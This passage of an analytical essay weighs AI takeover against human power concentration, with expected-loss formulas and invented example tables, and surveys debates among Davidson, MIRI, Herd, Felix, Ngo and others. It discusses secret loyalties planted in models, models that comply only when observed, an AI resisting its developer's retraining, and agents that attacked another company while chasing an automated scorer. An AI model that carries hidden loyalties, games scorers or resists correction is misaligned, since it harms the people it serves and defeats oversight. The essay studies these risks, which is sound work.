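| A published set of principles | Lowers the risk if the principles are sound and people can still correct the AI | Lowers the risk if the principles forbid helping with a coup and no small group can change them |

A faulty model is easiest to repair if it obeys its developer, but this requires trusting whoever runs the company. Davidson said in the interview that Elon Musk was already changing the chatbot Grok's instructions so that it would promote political views Musk liked. This is far less serious than a coup, but the same authority over a model that ran government offices would give its holder far more power.

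A model that obeys its user only within the law would not join an armed coup or an illegal hacking operation, whether a person or its own goals had prompted it. But some steps towards a coup may be legal. In another scenario from Davidson and colleagues, an AI company trains a model to replace its senior engineers and follow any lawful instruction. Some engineers ask for ethical limits as well, but managers reject the limits as bad for productivity. The model would then help an executive insert a secret loyalty if no law prohibited it.

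The law can also be unclear, especially in a constitutional crisis where two authorities each claim to be acting legally. Davidson suggested that an AI could follow its best prediction of how Supreme Court judges would rule if they were acting in good faith. Without the good-faith condition, judges who joined a coup could lead the AI to support it too. Filan worried instead that perfect obedience to the law might prevent changes that later generations would welcome, such as American independence, which was illegal. Davidson conceded that even a careful version of the rule might lock in too much.

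The principles a developer publishes for its models, such as OpenAI's model spec or Anthropic's constitution, can cover acts that the law does not. Davidson and colleagues want such documents to forbid models from helping anyone stage a coup, evade a developer's security or insert a secret loyalty. They wrote in April 2025 that the rules then in force had not been designed for this danger. They also want developers to publish how well their models follow the rules, since a secret loyalty would not appear in the published text.

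Publishing principles lets outsiders object when a company weakens them, but it doesn't stop the company. A company might be more likely to weaken very strict principles, because they would block useful work and give leaders a respectable reason to relax them.

A harder choice is what the AI should do if its developer tries to retrain it to help with a coup. An AI that resisted would protect people from a corrupt developer. But if its training had gone wrong, it might resist an honest developer just as firmly, which is the danger that corrigibility is supposed to remove. A compromise would be an AI that refused to help anyone seize power but never resisted shutdown or retraining. Would-be dictators could then try to retrain it, so the company would need controls that require several independent people to act together to change the model.

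## Weighing a lower risk of takeover against a higher risk of tyranny

Two people could agree exactly on how a measure would change the risks of AI takeover and power concentration, and still disagree about whether to adopt it. They might differ on how likely a takeover is to begin with, or on how bad rule by a few people would be compared with a takeover. A short formula helps show how much each disagreement matters.

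### Expected loss

Let *m* be the chance of an AI takeover, and *c* the chance of extreme power concentration if humans avoid a takeover. Let *M* and *K* be the losses from takeover and power concentration, on a scale where 0 is a future with neither. The expected loss, meaning the average loss weighted by probability, is:

*mM* + (1 − *m*)*cK*

The factor (1 − *m*) is included because people can misuse their control over AI only if they still have it. Avoiding a takeover replaces a loss of *M* with an expected loss of *cK*, so it is worthwhile as long as *cK* is smaller than *M*. If *c* is 10 per cent, rule by a few would have to be more than ten times as bad as a takeover for avoiding the takeover to do harm.

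Most disputed measures also raise *c*, which makes the choice harder. Suppose a measure cuts *m* by 30 per cent and raises *c* from 0.10 to 0.14. These numbers and those in the table are invented. The loss from takeover is 1 throughout the table.

| Chance of takeover without the measure (*m*) | Loss from power concentration (*K*) | Expected loss without the measure | Expected loss with it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
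| 0.10 | 1 | 0.190 | 0.200 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 0.550 | 0.441 |
| 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.145 | 0.135 |

In the top row, the measure lowers *m* from 0.10 to 0.07, which reduces the expected loss from takeover by 0.03. But it raises the expected loss from power concentration from 0.090 to 0.130, so it does slightly more harm than good. If the chance of takeover is instead 50 per cent, the same 30 per cent cut reduces the expected loss by 0.15, which easily outweighs the harm. In the bottom row, the chance of takeover is again 10 per cent, but power concentration counts as half as bad, so the measure is again worthwhile.

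If takeover and power concentration are equally bad, this measure is worth adopting when the chance of takeover is above about 13 per cent. This threshold falls to 7 per cent if power concentration is half as bad as takeover, and rises to 27 per cent if it is twice as bad.

### How likely is a takeover?

Published estimates fall on both sides of these break-even points. In their Forethought note, Hadshar and Davidson put the chance of doom from misalignment below 10 per cent, but they have not modelled how that risk trades off against power concentration. MIRI's *The Problem* says the institute's research leaders put the chance of human extinction at "upward of 90%" unless governments respond aggressively and soon.

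The table shows how much these estimates matter. The assumptions are again that the measure cuts *m* by 30 per cent, that *c* starts at 0.10 and that the two losses are equal.

| Chance of takeover without the measure | Highest *c* at which the measure is still worthwhile |
| --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 0.11 |
| 0.10 | 0.13 |
| 0.50 | 0.31 |
| 0.90 | 0.76 |

Someone who thinks takeover has a 5 per cent chance should reject the measure if it adds much more than one percentage point to the risk of tyranny. Someone who puts the chance of takeover at 90 per cent could accept the measure even if it raised the risk of tyranny to 75 per cent.

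People with high estimates also have reason to want much stronger measures, since a 30 per cent cut would still leave someone who started at 90 per cent with a 63 per cent chance of takeover. Suppose a drastic measure cut *m* by nine-tenths but raised *c* to 0.50. The expected loss would fall from 0.91 to about 0.55 for someone who started at 90 per cent, but rise from 0.19 to about 0.51 for someone who started at 10 per cent. These two people could agree on the effects of each policy and still consider each other's choice reckless.

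MIRI's estimate depends on the claim that developers cannot reliably give a superintelligence the goals they want. Training shapes what a model does under observation, and an AI can obey when that suits it without having the intended goals. Developers normally improve their methods by trial and error, but they might not survive an error with superintelligence. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *The Problem* objects that the argument depends too heavily on very fast progress, and would be less critical of a weaker conclusion, such as that survival seems uncertain. If progress were slower, researchers would have longer to study AI of roughly human ability before anyone built something far stronger.

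Estimates from the same expert can support opposite policies. MIRI quotes Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in AI, as saying that a 10 per cent chance of AI wiping out humanity within 20 years would be a reasonable figure to give governments. In April 2024, Hinton said that the existential threat was actually "more than 50%". If the losses from takeover and tyranny were equal, the milder measure would fail at 10 per cent and pass easily at 50 per cent.

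These figures also don't all measure *m*. MIRI's is for extinction without a strong policy response, whereas *m* should account for whatever governments would do anyway. If governments were already going to impose strict limits on AI, MIRI's own researchers should use a lower *m* to judge an additional measure. Hadshar and Davidson don't say what policies their estimate assumes.

Any precise value for *c* is mostly a guess, because there is even less evidence to base it on. 80,000 Hours considers the chance of extreme power concentration high enough to be very concerning, but gives no number. Caplan's figures for a lasting world dictatorship predate modern AI and cover a different set of causes.

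### Could a human dictator be worse than a rogue AI?

In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, first posted in January 2025, Tom Davidson argues that *K* could be larger than *M*. Evolution rewarded humans for being selfish when they could get away with it, and ordinary life often still does. Developers try to reward AI models for being helpful and honest, and can watch them much more closely than society can watch a person. Davidson finds current models nicer and more ethical than people usually are.

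Most people, and perhaps most AI systems, would never seize control of the world, so the comparison has to be between a human who would and an AI that would. The human would probably be more self-obsessed and ruthless than average, and might be sadistic or vengeful. The AI's takeover would show that its developers' alignment methods had failed badly. People also know much less about the range of values an AI might have than about the range of human values, so Davidson accepts that this comparison makes the AI look worse than comparing the average human with the average AI would.

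Davidson answers that alignment could partly succeed, so an AI that had not learned to stay under human control might still have learned broadly decent goals. Davidson also expects an AI capable of taking over to avoid disastrous mistakes that a human might make, though a human who followed AI advice could avoid them too.

Davidson's main doubt about the argument is that developers may train future models largely on automatically scored tasks, which reward efficiency and persistence more than kindness. An AI with those drives might use the future for something nearly worthless to people. The Hugging Face incident makes this doubt more serious, because the agents attacked another company while trying to satisfy an automated scorer. The incident doesn't suggest that AI systems are cruel, but it gives reason to doubt that models trained to succeed at tasks will behave decently.

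Davidson leans towards thinking that an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one. Several readers of the LessWrong version of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* disagreed. One pointed out that models trained by reward often learn goals completely different from the intended ones, and saw no reason to expect humans to recognise those goals as good. This reader also thought an AI takeover was much more likely than a human one to cause extinction, since almost no competent human wants that. People living under a tyranny would still have some chance of a better future, which extinction would rule out.

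Another reader replied that nobody has ever had enough power to show what an unconstrained human would do. Hitler protected his inner circle, but he also needed its help. A dictator who could replace people with more agreeable AI companions might kill nearly everyone. The first reader answered that most human desires are about other people, so even a bad ruler would probably want to keep some around. If so, some people would survive, but the ruler might still treat them badly.

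A further objection is that the difficulty of alignment affects both *m* and *M*. If alignment is hard, an AI is more likely to seize power and more likely to have terrible goals when it does. People with a high estimate of *m* therefore have reason to choose a high *M* too, and people who expect alignment to be easy have reason to choose a low one. Their verdicts on the same measure then differ even more than the tables show.

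Davidson still has reason to want to avoid AI takeover. Even if tyranny were twice as bad as takeover, avoiding takeover would prevent most of the loss if the chance of tyranny afterwards were only 10 per cent. In the 2025 interview with Filan, Davidson ranked AI-enabled coups second in importance to AI takeover, but he considered additional work on coups more important because so few people were working on them.

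### The argument that secure power improves people

Seth Herd argues for a much lower *K* in a 2026 essay, *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*. Herd imagines one person permanently controlling an artificial superintelligence (ASI) that obeys instructions. Herd thinks the result would probably be good, because such a ruler would be free of the pressures that made past rulers cruel.

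Kings and dictators risked torture and death if they lost power. They competed for scarce wealth and needed their subjects' labour. They also got bad information, since officials had reason to flatter them. For example, a Soviet regional party chief promised Khrushchev he could triple meat production, then slaughtered so many animals that he crippled production for years. Herd attributes much of the suffering under dictatorships to such incompetence, ignorance and greed, and relatively little to sadism.

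A ruler with an obedient superintelligence would have nothing to fear, and could make everyone else rich while giving up almost nothing. The AI could also give honest answers about which policies were hurting people. Herd writes that "secure power probably purifies", believing that most people have more goodwill than ill will towards others and that decades or centuries of safety would let this goodwill grow.

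Herd puts the chance of a good or very good outcome at 90 to 99 per cent, and the chance of a very bad one at 1 to 10 per cent. If a very bad outcome were as bad as an AI takeover and the other outcomes did no harm, *K* would be between 0.01 and 0.10. The measure in the first table would then be worth adopting even if the chance of takeover were below 2 per cent. But a sadist with absolute power could create suffering worse than extinction. If that outcome were ten times as bad as a takeover and had a 5 per cent chance, *K* would go back up to 0.5.

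A reader of the essay objected that its examples support the opposite conclusion, because a ruler who tortures people for a small profit is evil even if the ruler would stop once the profit was gone. Herd replied that profit would no longer matter and that most powerful people still have more empathy than sadism. That answers the point about money, but a ruler might hurt people for other reasons, such as sexual gratification or status.

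Herd's position grew out of *How risky would it be to make powerful AI obey one or a few people?*, a debate with a writer who posts as cousin_it. A commenter there doubted that comfort makes people better, since moral progress often comes from hardship and a sense that something is wrong. The commenter imagined a three-year-old who gets every wish from an AI and never faces an unwanted challenge. That child would be unlikely to grow into a good adult, and an all-powerful adult might likewise stop growing. The ruler's views would also depend heavily on the ideas the AI happened to encourage.

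Herd answered that the ruler doesn't need to become wiser, because someone who even slightly prefers that others be happy rather than suffer could tell the AI to make other people's lives better. This argument is stronger than the one about moral growth because it requires only a little goodwill, but it still depends on who gets the power. Herd conceded that competition for power favours bad people and makes them worse, and that sociopaths are overrepresented among the powerful.

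80,000 Hours finds similar arguments uncompelling, though it suggests that a completely secure ruler would have less reason to repress people and that AI could make even powerless people very rich. One of its reasons is that a ruler who faced no consequences could easily abandon good intentions. It also counts the absence of checks on a small group among the reasons for atrocities like the Khmer Rouge's murder of a quarter of all Cambodians between 1975 and 1979.

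It also argues that humanity could still lose a great deal under a kind dictator. One person's values would shape a future that might otherwise contain many ways of life. If Victorian rulers had held permanent power, their moral blind spots might have become permanent policy. Herd's 1 to 10 per cent doesn't include this loss, because the loss could occur even in futures that Herd counts as good.

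Herd presents concentrated power as risky, but less bad than letting many people control AI that can invent weapons and build still stronger AI. Much of the case for concentration depends on how dangerous such widespread control would be. Herd would prefer a pause in AI development to either option if one were achievable.

### Cheap weapons and the need for a monopoly

A weapon is offence-dominant if attacking with it is much easier than defending against it. *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?*, a forum essay by a writer named Felix, argues that advanced AI will make such weapons cheap and that some monopoly on power will therefore be necessary. This is close to Bostrom's argument about black balls, with AI inventing the dangerous technology.

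Felix reasons as follows:

1. Advanced AI will be able to design cheap weapons that could kill a large share of humanity.
2. Training this kind of AI will get cheaper every year, so more and more people will be able to do it.
3. Fear of retaliation restrains a few governments, but it can't restrain thousands of groups, some of them irrational or eager to die.
4. Defenders must stop every kind of attack, while attackers can choose the one that nobody is ready for.
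5. A central authority must therefore keep dangerous AI from spreading, and must stay stronger than everyone it polices.

On the fourth point, Felix notes that releasing two pandemics at once would be far cheaper than preparing for several. A country could spend hundreds of billions of dollars on intercepting nuclear missiles, and an attacker could still send a bomb in a shipping container. Even if screening and monitoring made ordinary biological weapons manageable, they might not stop "mirror life", organisms built from mirror-image versions of the molecules that natural life uses.

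Felix expects the US and Chinese governments to take over the first superintelligence projects and deny the technology to everyone else. Most people might still live well, because keeping them comfortable would cost a tiny fraction of the wealth that AI created. Only a few of the people in charge would need to care about the public. They could deter the others from mistreating the public by threatening to use their own terrible weapons, just as North Korea's nuclear weapons deter the US from attacking it.

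A commenter on the essay draws the opposite lesson from the North Korean example. The weapons protect the regime, but North Korean citizens have no comparable way to threaten their own government, and they live under horrifying oppression. The commenter argues that ordinary people gained political rights when firearms let a peasant kill a knight, and that economic usefulness alone never protected them, since slaves were useful too. On this view, people keep their rights only as long as they can hurt the powerful, so cheap offensive weapons are a good thing.

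This is a striking argument, but a peasant with a gun could threaten a particular knight, while a group with an engineered virus would mostly threaten other ordinary people. The reply is more convincing about Felix's hope for kind rulers. People's urge to dominate others may be stronger than their generosity, and those without power could not make generous rulers keep their promises.

In the debate with Herd, a critic of concentration questioned whether small groups will ever threaten the whole world. The critic argued that powerful states have always been able to kill huge numbers of people, as the Mongol conquests showed, and that even now only they can build nuclear weapons. The most likely weapons for a small group would copy themselves, like viruses or computer worms, and the world's "immune systems" against these improve along with the technology. Another commenter replied that this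 argument depends on defenders winning in every field, since a single exception could be enough for a catastrophe.

Herd adds that policing every laboratory and computer for such an exception would probably require mass surveillance, and whoever ran it would still hold concentrated power. Herd also mentions that encryption and publicly checkable AI might let many parties share the surveillance without exposing private information. No one has shown that this would work on the necessary scale.

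The formula leaves out attacks of this kind. Let *w* be the chance of a catastrophic attack in futures with neither a takeover nor extreme power concentration, and count such an attack as a loss of 1. In the first row of the first table, suppose that *w* is 5 per cent without the measure and 2 per cent with it. The measure would then reduce the expected loss from 0.231 to 0.216, so it would pass where it had narrowly failed before. These numbers are also invented, but they show how someone with little fear of misaligned AI could still support closed weights or chip controls.

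The argument supports only enough concentration to keep the most dangerous capabilities from spreading. A ban on publishing the weights of models with expert virology skills might do much of this while several companies and governments continued to check one another. Felix gets from nonproliferation to monopoly by claiming that the authority must be stronger than everyone else. That claim is plausible if the authority has to stop hostile states by force, but much less so if the states agree on the rule and each can verify that the others follow it.

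### Can concentrated power lower other risks?

80,000 Hours gives the most balanced treatment of these benefits, listing three ways concentrated power might make AI safer. A sole developer would have no competitors pushing it to cut corners on safety. War between great powers would no longer be a danger if one country held all the power. And fewer people could misuse biological weapons or other dangerous technologies if only one actor had access to them.

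80,000 Hours gives three answers. Humanity has other ways to manage these risks, including regulation, international agreements and technical progress. The struggle to reach a world with one ruler might also be far more dangerous than that world, because competitors who could lose everything would take greater risks. Finally, some measures against power concentration, such as audits for hidden loyalties, also make takeover less likely.

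The answer about the struggle is the strongest because it challenges a comparison that Herd and Felix both rely on. They mainly compare a settled world where one group has advanced AI with a settled world where many groups do. If the path to a single ruler involved sabotage and rushed military AI, concentration might raise *m* before it could lower it. The answer about other ways to manage the risks is weaker because it shows only that such ways might exist. It would not reassure someone who thinks regulation and treaties are likely to fail.

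Lukas Finnveden, one of Davidson's co-authors on the coup report, examines a more extreme argument for concentrating power. If a human takeover were only a tenth as bad as an AI takeover and prevented one, it might seem worth accepting. Finnveden agrees that the remaining risk of AI takeover would be much lower after a successful human coup. A coup would end the AI race inside the country, though perhaps not abroad. It would also suggest that alignment was working, because AI systems strong enough to seize a country would have given a person control of it.

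But this second reason means that the coup itself would do little to prevent an AI takeover. If the AI systems were loyal enough to hand power to the coup's leader, they probably would not have taken over even without the coup. If they were misaligned, the coup would make an AI takeover easier, because its leader could not rely on other people to watch them. Finnveden therefore thinks a human coup would mostly replace futures in which nobody took over. Finnveden still thinks that anyone who considers human takeover only a tenth as bad as AI takeover should check carefully whether a measure against coups makes AI takeover more likely.

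80,000 Hours concludes that the overall effect of concentrated power on other AI risks is unclear. It doesn't deny there are trade-offs, and asks people working against power concentration to avoid making the other risks worse.

### Where the formula misleads

The formula treats each disaster as something that either happens completely or not at all, but most real outcomes would be partial. A licensing law might give four companies too much influence without bringing anyone close to dictatorship. The formula leaves out this harm if *c* counts only extreme power concentration. If *c* instead counts every increase in anyone's power, a single value of *K* will overstate the harm from most of them. A better calculation would use several levels of loss, but people would then have to guess a probability for each.

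Reversibility also matters. A lasting tyranny is worse than a brief one, and 80,000 Hours gives reasons to expect AI to make it last. Strikes would achieve nothing if AI did all the work, and AI systems could keep enforcing a dictator's wishes after his death. A larger *K* can reflect this, but the formula leaves out the possibility of changing course. If two measures had the same effects on *m* and *c*, but one expired after two years and the other was permanent, the temporary one would be better, because people might know much more about both risks by the time it expired.

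The formula is least helpful when nobody knows whether a measure raises or lowers a risk. For instance, experts disagree about whether centralizing AI development would ease the race with China or intensify it. A measure's effect on the concentration of power can be just as uncertain. 80,000 Hours points out that government oversight of AI companies might prevent company leaders from seizing power but might also make it easier for officials to do so.

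Suppose the chance of takeover, *m*, is 50 per cent and the two losses are equal. Suppose also that a measure is certain to raise *c* from 0.10 to 0.14 and equally likely to raise or lower *m* by 30 per cent of its value. On average, the measure leaves the risk of takeover unchanged, so the expected loss rises from 0.55 to 0.57. To favour the measure, someone would have to be at least 58 per cent confident that it lowers the risk of takeover. That is a modest requirement, but anyone who shares Hadshar and Davidson's guess that centralization would intensify the race with China might not be that confident about a centralized project.

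## Whether the two risks can be ranked separately

The expected-loss formula counts AI takeover and power concentration in a single sum. Many people who decide where money and effort should go work differently. They rate each problem on its own, as 80,000 Hours does, and then look for ways to reduce the ones they rated highest. The case against doing this with takeover and concentration has four premises:

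1. The leading countermeasures raise the risk of power concentration.
2. These cross-effects are large enough to change which measures people should choose.
3. Measures that lower both risks cannot replace the ones that trade one risk for the other.
4. Anyone who ranks each risk alone ignores the cross-effects.

If all four are true, separate rankings will sometimes lead careful people to choose the wrong measures.

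In 2023, a commenter on LessWrong asked people to face this trade-off openly. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, the entrepreneur Konwinski (2026) takes the dangers of advanced AI seriously but calls the instinct to centralize access one of the least examined assumptions in the debate. *AI centralization and the One Ring*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts that a single AGI project might be the best option available. But it argues that whoever chooses this option should stay aware of what is wrong with it, since people who stand to gain power have many reasons to ignore its problems. Leaders who took these problems seriously would be more likely to look for alternatives first, and to run the project carefully if they found none.

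### Which measures concentrate power, and how much

The first premise is true of a single national project, closed access to the strongest models, and licences that exempt a few developers. It is doubtful for a halt that binds everyone, because such a halt stops the leader from extending its lead.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is a good test because its designers tried to avoid the problem. It recommends Plan A, in which the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040, about ten years later than it would otherwise arrive. AI research would be open to outsiders, and AI would spread widely through society. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the plan, welcomes two of its features: a smaller gap between the models AI companies use internally and those everyone else gets, and public knowledge of how developers train their models.

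But even a plan meant to spread power could leave in place the means to concentrate it. The plan still requires control of nearly all AI chips, in licensed and audited data centres, according to *Introducing Plan A*. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement also asked why the scenario never considers a US government takeover of the AI companies, when the legal powers exist and the political motives would be strong.

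*Resilience via fragmented power* objects more generally that a misaligned AI or a malevolent group is dangerous only if it can exercise a lot of power, so dividing power should protect people from both. This is a good reason not to let any one AI system run an army or an economy, but a weaker reason to want many frontier developers, because each of them could build a system that nobody can contain.

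So the first premise holds for several leading measures but not all, which is enough for the argument to continue. The second premise is harder to establish. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that someone who predicts a catastrophe from concentrated influence also has to explain how that influence becomes harmful and why attempts to correct it fail. It adds that neither concentrated access nor wide diffusion is automatically safe.

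Cross-effects also matter less when one measure reduces the target risk far more than its rivals do. Suppose a measure lowers the chance of AI takeover by 30 percentage points and raises the chance of power concentration by 4, while the only alternative lowers them by 0.5 and 2 points. The first measure is better unless a point of concentration risk is more than about 4.9 times as bad as a point of takeover risk. Researchers at MIRI could accept the first premise on these grounds and reject the second.

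The second premise is much more plausible when two measures work about equally well against takeover. Hadshar and Davidson's tentative case against a single Western project, written for Forethought, is a real example, because the cross-effect on the concentration of power decides it. But nobody has measured any of these effects, so the premise remains a judgement about particular measures.

### Can shared measures do the whole job?

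The natural objection to the third premise is that nobody has to trade one risk for the other if enough measures lower both. The many candidates include a pause in AI development and good protection for whistleblowers, which Hutchinson (2026) mentions in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* In a July 2026 essay, *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, adds several more, including better alignment research, stronger defences against hackers and engineered viruses, laws against using AI for surveillance or to seize power, and strong AI models for the bodies that oversee governments.

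The most ambitious candidate is full openness about AI research. *Total research transparency would be nice*, by a member of METR's staff, argues that it would make secret loyalties much harder to insert into systems that governments and armies depend on. But governments would have to force some of the world's most powerful companies to give up very valuable secrets, and the US would lose much of its lead over China. The essay predicts a more limited system, based on outside auditors.

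*AI 2040 transparency plan*, which recommends full openness as part of Plan A, sets out what each alternative would give up.

| Option | Strongest security for research secrets | New training runs | Informed public debate on safety |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total research transparency | No | Yes | Yes, very |
| Filtered transparency | Partial, depending on what is redacted | Yes | Depends on what is redacted |
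| Algorithmic security | Maybe | Yes | No |
| Ban on AI research that needs a lot of compute | Not needed, since nobody finds new algorithms | No | Not needed, since there are no new models to judge |

Openness lets outsiders check for both misalignment and secret loyalties, but it also lets careless developers learn how to train strong models more cheaply. A measure that seems to lower both risks can therefore have its own trade-off. How serious the trade-off is here depends largely on whether controls on chips hold.

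Lamerton and Roger's auditors almost never found a narrow loyalty by talking to a model, and audits do nothing about a developer that refuses to let auditors in. So the third premise is probably true for now. Shared measures could help a lot, but someone who expects a takeover within a few years would have good reason to want stronger measures as well.

The argument doesn't need a premise that strong. Suppose audits could replace every other measure. Ranking separately would do no harm if audits were also the best measure against each risk alone, because both rankings would select them. But if audits were only second best against each risk, both rankings would pass them over. Separate ranking would then do more damage than if the third premise were true, because the damage would have been easy to avoid.

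### Two teams and three measures

The table uses invented numbers to show how this could happen. It gives the change in each risk that each measure causes, in percentage points. The last column adds the two changes, treating a point of either risk as equally bad.

| Measure | AI takeover | Power concentration | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single project | −3 | +4 | +1 |
| Wide release of model weights | +3 | −3 | 0 |
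| Audits for hidden objectives | −2 | −2 | −4 |
| Single project and wide release together | 0 | +1 | +1 |

Suppose one team works only on takeover, another works only on power concentration, and each can carry out one measure. The takeover team chooses the single project because it cuts the risk of takeover by 3 points, while audits would cut it by 2. The concentration team chooses wide release because it cuts the risk of concentration more than audits would. Together, the two measures leave the risk of takeover unchanged and raise the risk of concentration by a point, so doing nothing would have been better. Someone ranking the measures by their effects on both risks would have chosen audits.

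Neither team has made a mistake by its own standard, so neither would find a problem by checking its own work. The takeover team can truthfully report that its project cut the risk by 3 points.

Adding the effects assumes that the measures don't interact. But a single project would lose much of its purpose if anyone could download its models, so the two policies might offset each other even more than the sum suggests. Separate rankings can go badly wrong, but whether they do also depends on the numbers. If the single project cut the risk of takeover by 12 points, the two teams would together reduce that risk by 9 points and raise the risk of concentration by 1, which is better than audits alone.

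### A shared exchange rate or a cap

The teams could avoid the bad result without merging, but each would have to score a measure by the sum of its effects on both risks. The single project would then score +1 for the takeover team, and wide release would score 0 for the concentration team. Audits would score −4 for both, so both would choose them. One team could carry out the audits while the other spent its budget on something else.

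The two teams' rankings also match at other exchange rates. Let *r* be the number of points of takeover risk that are as bad as one point of concentration risk, and let *T* and *C* be a measure's effects on takeover risk and concentration risk. The takeover team ranks measures by *T* + *rC*, and the concentration team ranks them by *C* + *T*/*r*. The second expression is the first divided by *r*, so both teams always put the measures in the same order.

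In the example, audits beat the single project if *r* is above one-sixth, and they beat wide release if *r* is below 5. So people could disagree considerably about whether a dictator would be worse than a rogue AI and still agree on audits. But if each team sets its own extreme rate, they would choose different measures again. The takeover team would go back to the single project at a rate of 0.1, and the concentration team would go back to wide release at 6.

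The method also depends on honest estimates, but each team has a reason to understate the harm it does to the other's goal. Someone outside both teams should probably estimate these effects, or each team could estimate the other's.

It is simpler for the teams to agree on a cap, so that no measure may raise the other risk by more than, for example, 1 point. This rules out the single project and wide release. Both teams then choose audits, without having to agree on how bad a dictatorship would be.

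A cap ignores the size of the benefit. It would reject a measure that cut takeover risk by 20 points and raised concentration risk by 2, although that measure is more than four times as good as audits if the two risks are weighted equally. A cap can also be too lax, because ten measures that each raised concentration risk by 1 point would all pass, and together they might raise it by 10. The cap should therefore apply to the total. An exchange rate suits harm that grows steadily, while a cap makes more sense if the harm jumps at some point, such as when the last developer able to check the leader disappears.

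Even with a perfect exchange rate, the two teams would still be connected because they share resources. In *Averting Catastrophes*, the economists Martin and Pindyck (2015) study how a society should choose among several disasters it could prevent. In one example, two catastrophes are certain to happen, and each would halve future consumption. Preventing either one would cost 35 per cent of consumption, now and in the future. Society would be willing to pay up to 40 per cent to prevent one of them, so each project passes a cost-benefit test on its own. But once society has paid for the first, preventing the second is worth only 33 per cent of what is left, less than the 35 per cent it would cost, so the best policy is to prevent one and accept the other.

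Martin and Pindyck also give an example with three catastrophes. If society could prevent only one, it should choose the one that is by far the most beneficial to prevent. Yet the best policy overall is to prevent only the other two. Starting with the worst risk and working down the list would therefore give the wrong answer.

This applies only to measures that are large relative to the economy. Audits and whistleblower laws are far too cheap, so two teams could fund them separately without trouble. A decades-long halt in AI development might be large enough if it meant giving up most of the growth that AI would have brought.

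### Ranking risks, ranking measures and dividing labour

The fourth premise conflates three activities. People rank risks by asking which one it would be best to remove, rank measures by asking which policy to adopt, and divide labour by deciding who will study what. The two-team example is an objection to choosing a measure directly from a ranking of risks. It doesn't show that the ranking was false, or that one person should work on everything.

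People in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, have argued for years about whether problems can be ranked separately from the measures against them. *Understanding and evaluating EA's cause prioritisation* questions whether anyone can tell which problem deserves priority before assessing the measures available against it. According to *Doing Prioritization Better*, sorting measures into problem areas and ranking the areas is only one of several approaches, but most of the movement's main organisations work with three broad areas, one of which is global catastrophic risks. AI takeover and extreme power concentration would both belong in that area, so a funder could compare measures across the two without changing the areas it uses.

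A small survey shows that ranking the risks settles little. The philosopher Will MacAskill, replying to Hutchinson, reported the answers of 16 people at a February 2026 meeting on existential security. Respondents had to choose a problem for a hypothetical, highly capable person who could work productively on anything. AI-enabled concentration of human power came first and misaligned power-seeking AI second. MacAskill warned that the sample was tiny and probably biased.

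Even if the respondents were right, the person they sent to work on power concentration might design audits or campaign for the release of model weights. In the two-team example, the audits would lower the risk of takeover by 2 points and the campaign would raise it by 3. The survey's question doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of work.

Some writers would have decision-makers consider both aims from the start. In its constitution, quoted in *Constitutional adapters* (2026), Anthropic lists a global takeover by AIs and an illegitimate seizure of power by humans together among the most catastrophic outcomes, and asks its model, Claude, to bear both in mind. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) similarly suggests that AI governance treat central controls (such as an oversight body that can demand documents) and dispersed ones (such as competition between open and private models) as equally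 legitimate, and weigh them case by case. This is better than ignoring one side, but calling the controls equally legitimate doesn't establish how much of one risk to accept in order to reduce the other, so two people could keep both risks in mind and still reach opposite decisions about the same project.

Studying the two risks separately is mostly harmless. Few experts on how models learn hidden goals are also experts on military coups, and both groups will do better work by specialising. The separation becomes dangerous when specialists recommend policies and nobody is responsible for adding up the effects on both risks.

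### Ngo on power-seeking by the safety movement

Even someone who cared only about AI takeover might have a reason to avoid concentrating power. In his 2024 post *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, calls the AI safety community "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to do things that significantly increase its own power, whatever its motives. It raises a lot of money, seeks influence in governments and companies, and tries to keep research and model weights from being released. Every movement does some of this, but Ngo thinks this one does more than most because it is unusually focused on results, feels great urgency and concentrates on elites.

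Outsiders can't easily check anyone's motives, so they often judge a policy by its effect on the balance of power. Ngo describes this as one of the world's defence mechanisms. The backlash has included a movement for faster, open-source AI and strong criticism of developers who keep their models closed. Ngo expects the struggle to get harder as more people realise how much power they could gain by controlling AI, because people who are extremely good at winning such struggles will join in.

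Public backlash can change even a ranking based on takeover risk alone. In the two-team example, the single project cuts the risk of takeover by 3 points. If there were an even chance that backlash would end the project before it achieved anything, the expected cut would be only 1.5 points, and audits would be the better choice even for the takeover team.

Ngo suggests work that the public is likely to see as legitimate, such as informing people about AI and designing ways to stop power from becoming too concentrated. Ngo also thinks it matters more that officials are competent than that they already worry about AI. Finally, Ngo advises people not to see it as their job to "ensure" a good outcome. People who think that way want to control everyone who might spoil the plan, and each failure makes them want more control.

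Readers objected strongly. Some found it odd to hear this from an employee of OpenAI, which was seeking far more power than any safety group, and said that much of what Ngo described was an attempt to stop companies like it. Others said that designing an agency for a government to run gives the designer almost no power. Ngo replied that the label applies whatever the motive, and that most proposed safety rules would have people from the movement decide which models to allow.

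The point about OpenAI is fair, but it doesn't address the prediction of a backlash. A later reviewer challenges the post's usefulness more directly, accepting Ngo's facts but arguing that American politics was going to polarise over AI safety once the subject became prominent, however cooperatively the movement behaved. If so, avoiding concentrated power would win less goodwill than Ngo hopes, though it might still remove one of the opposition's better arguments.

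### Barak's case for narrow restrictions

Barak considers several ways the next decade or so could go badly, and warns that a measure against one can make another worse. For example, restricting access to AI helps against misuse and loss of control, while distributing it widely helps against concentrated power. Barak thinks neither extreme would turn out well. He favors narrow safety restrictions that address specific, measurable risks, and opposes broad restrictions based on hypothetical ones.

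One of the essay's scenarios shows why. The public blames AI for job losses and turns against it. Terrorists then use AI in a serious but limited attack, and the US government panics and bars new models from general release, so only AI companies and security agencies can use the strongest systems. China abandons open models and starts its own secret programme. Eventually one side believes it has a temporary advantage and is tempted to strike first. In this scenario, a measure against misuse concentrates access to AI and then makes war more likely. Barak guesses that if things go badly, the most likely reason is a combination of smaller failures like these.

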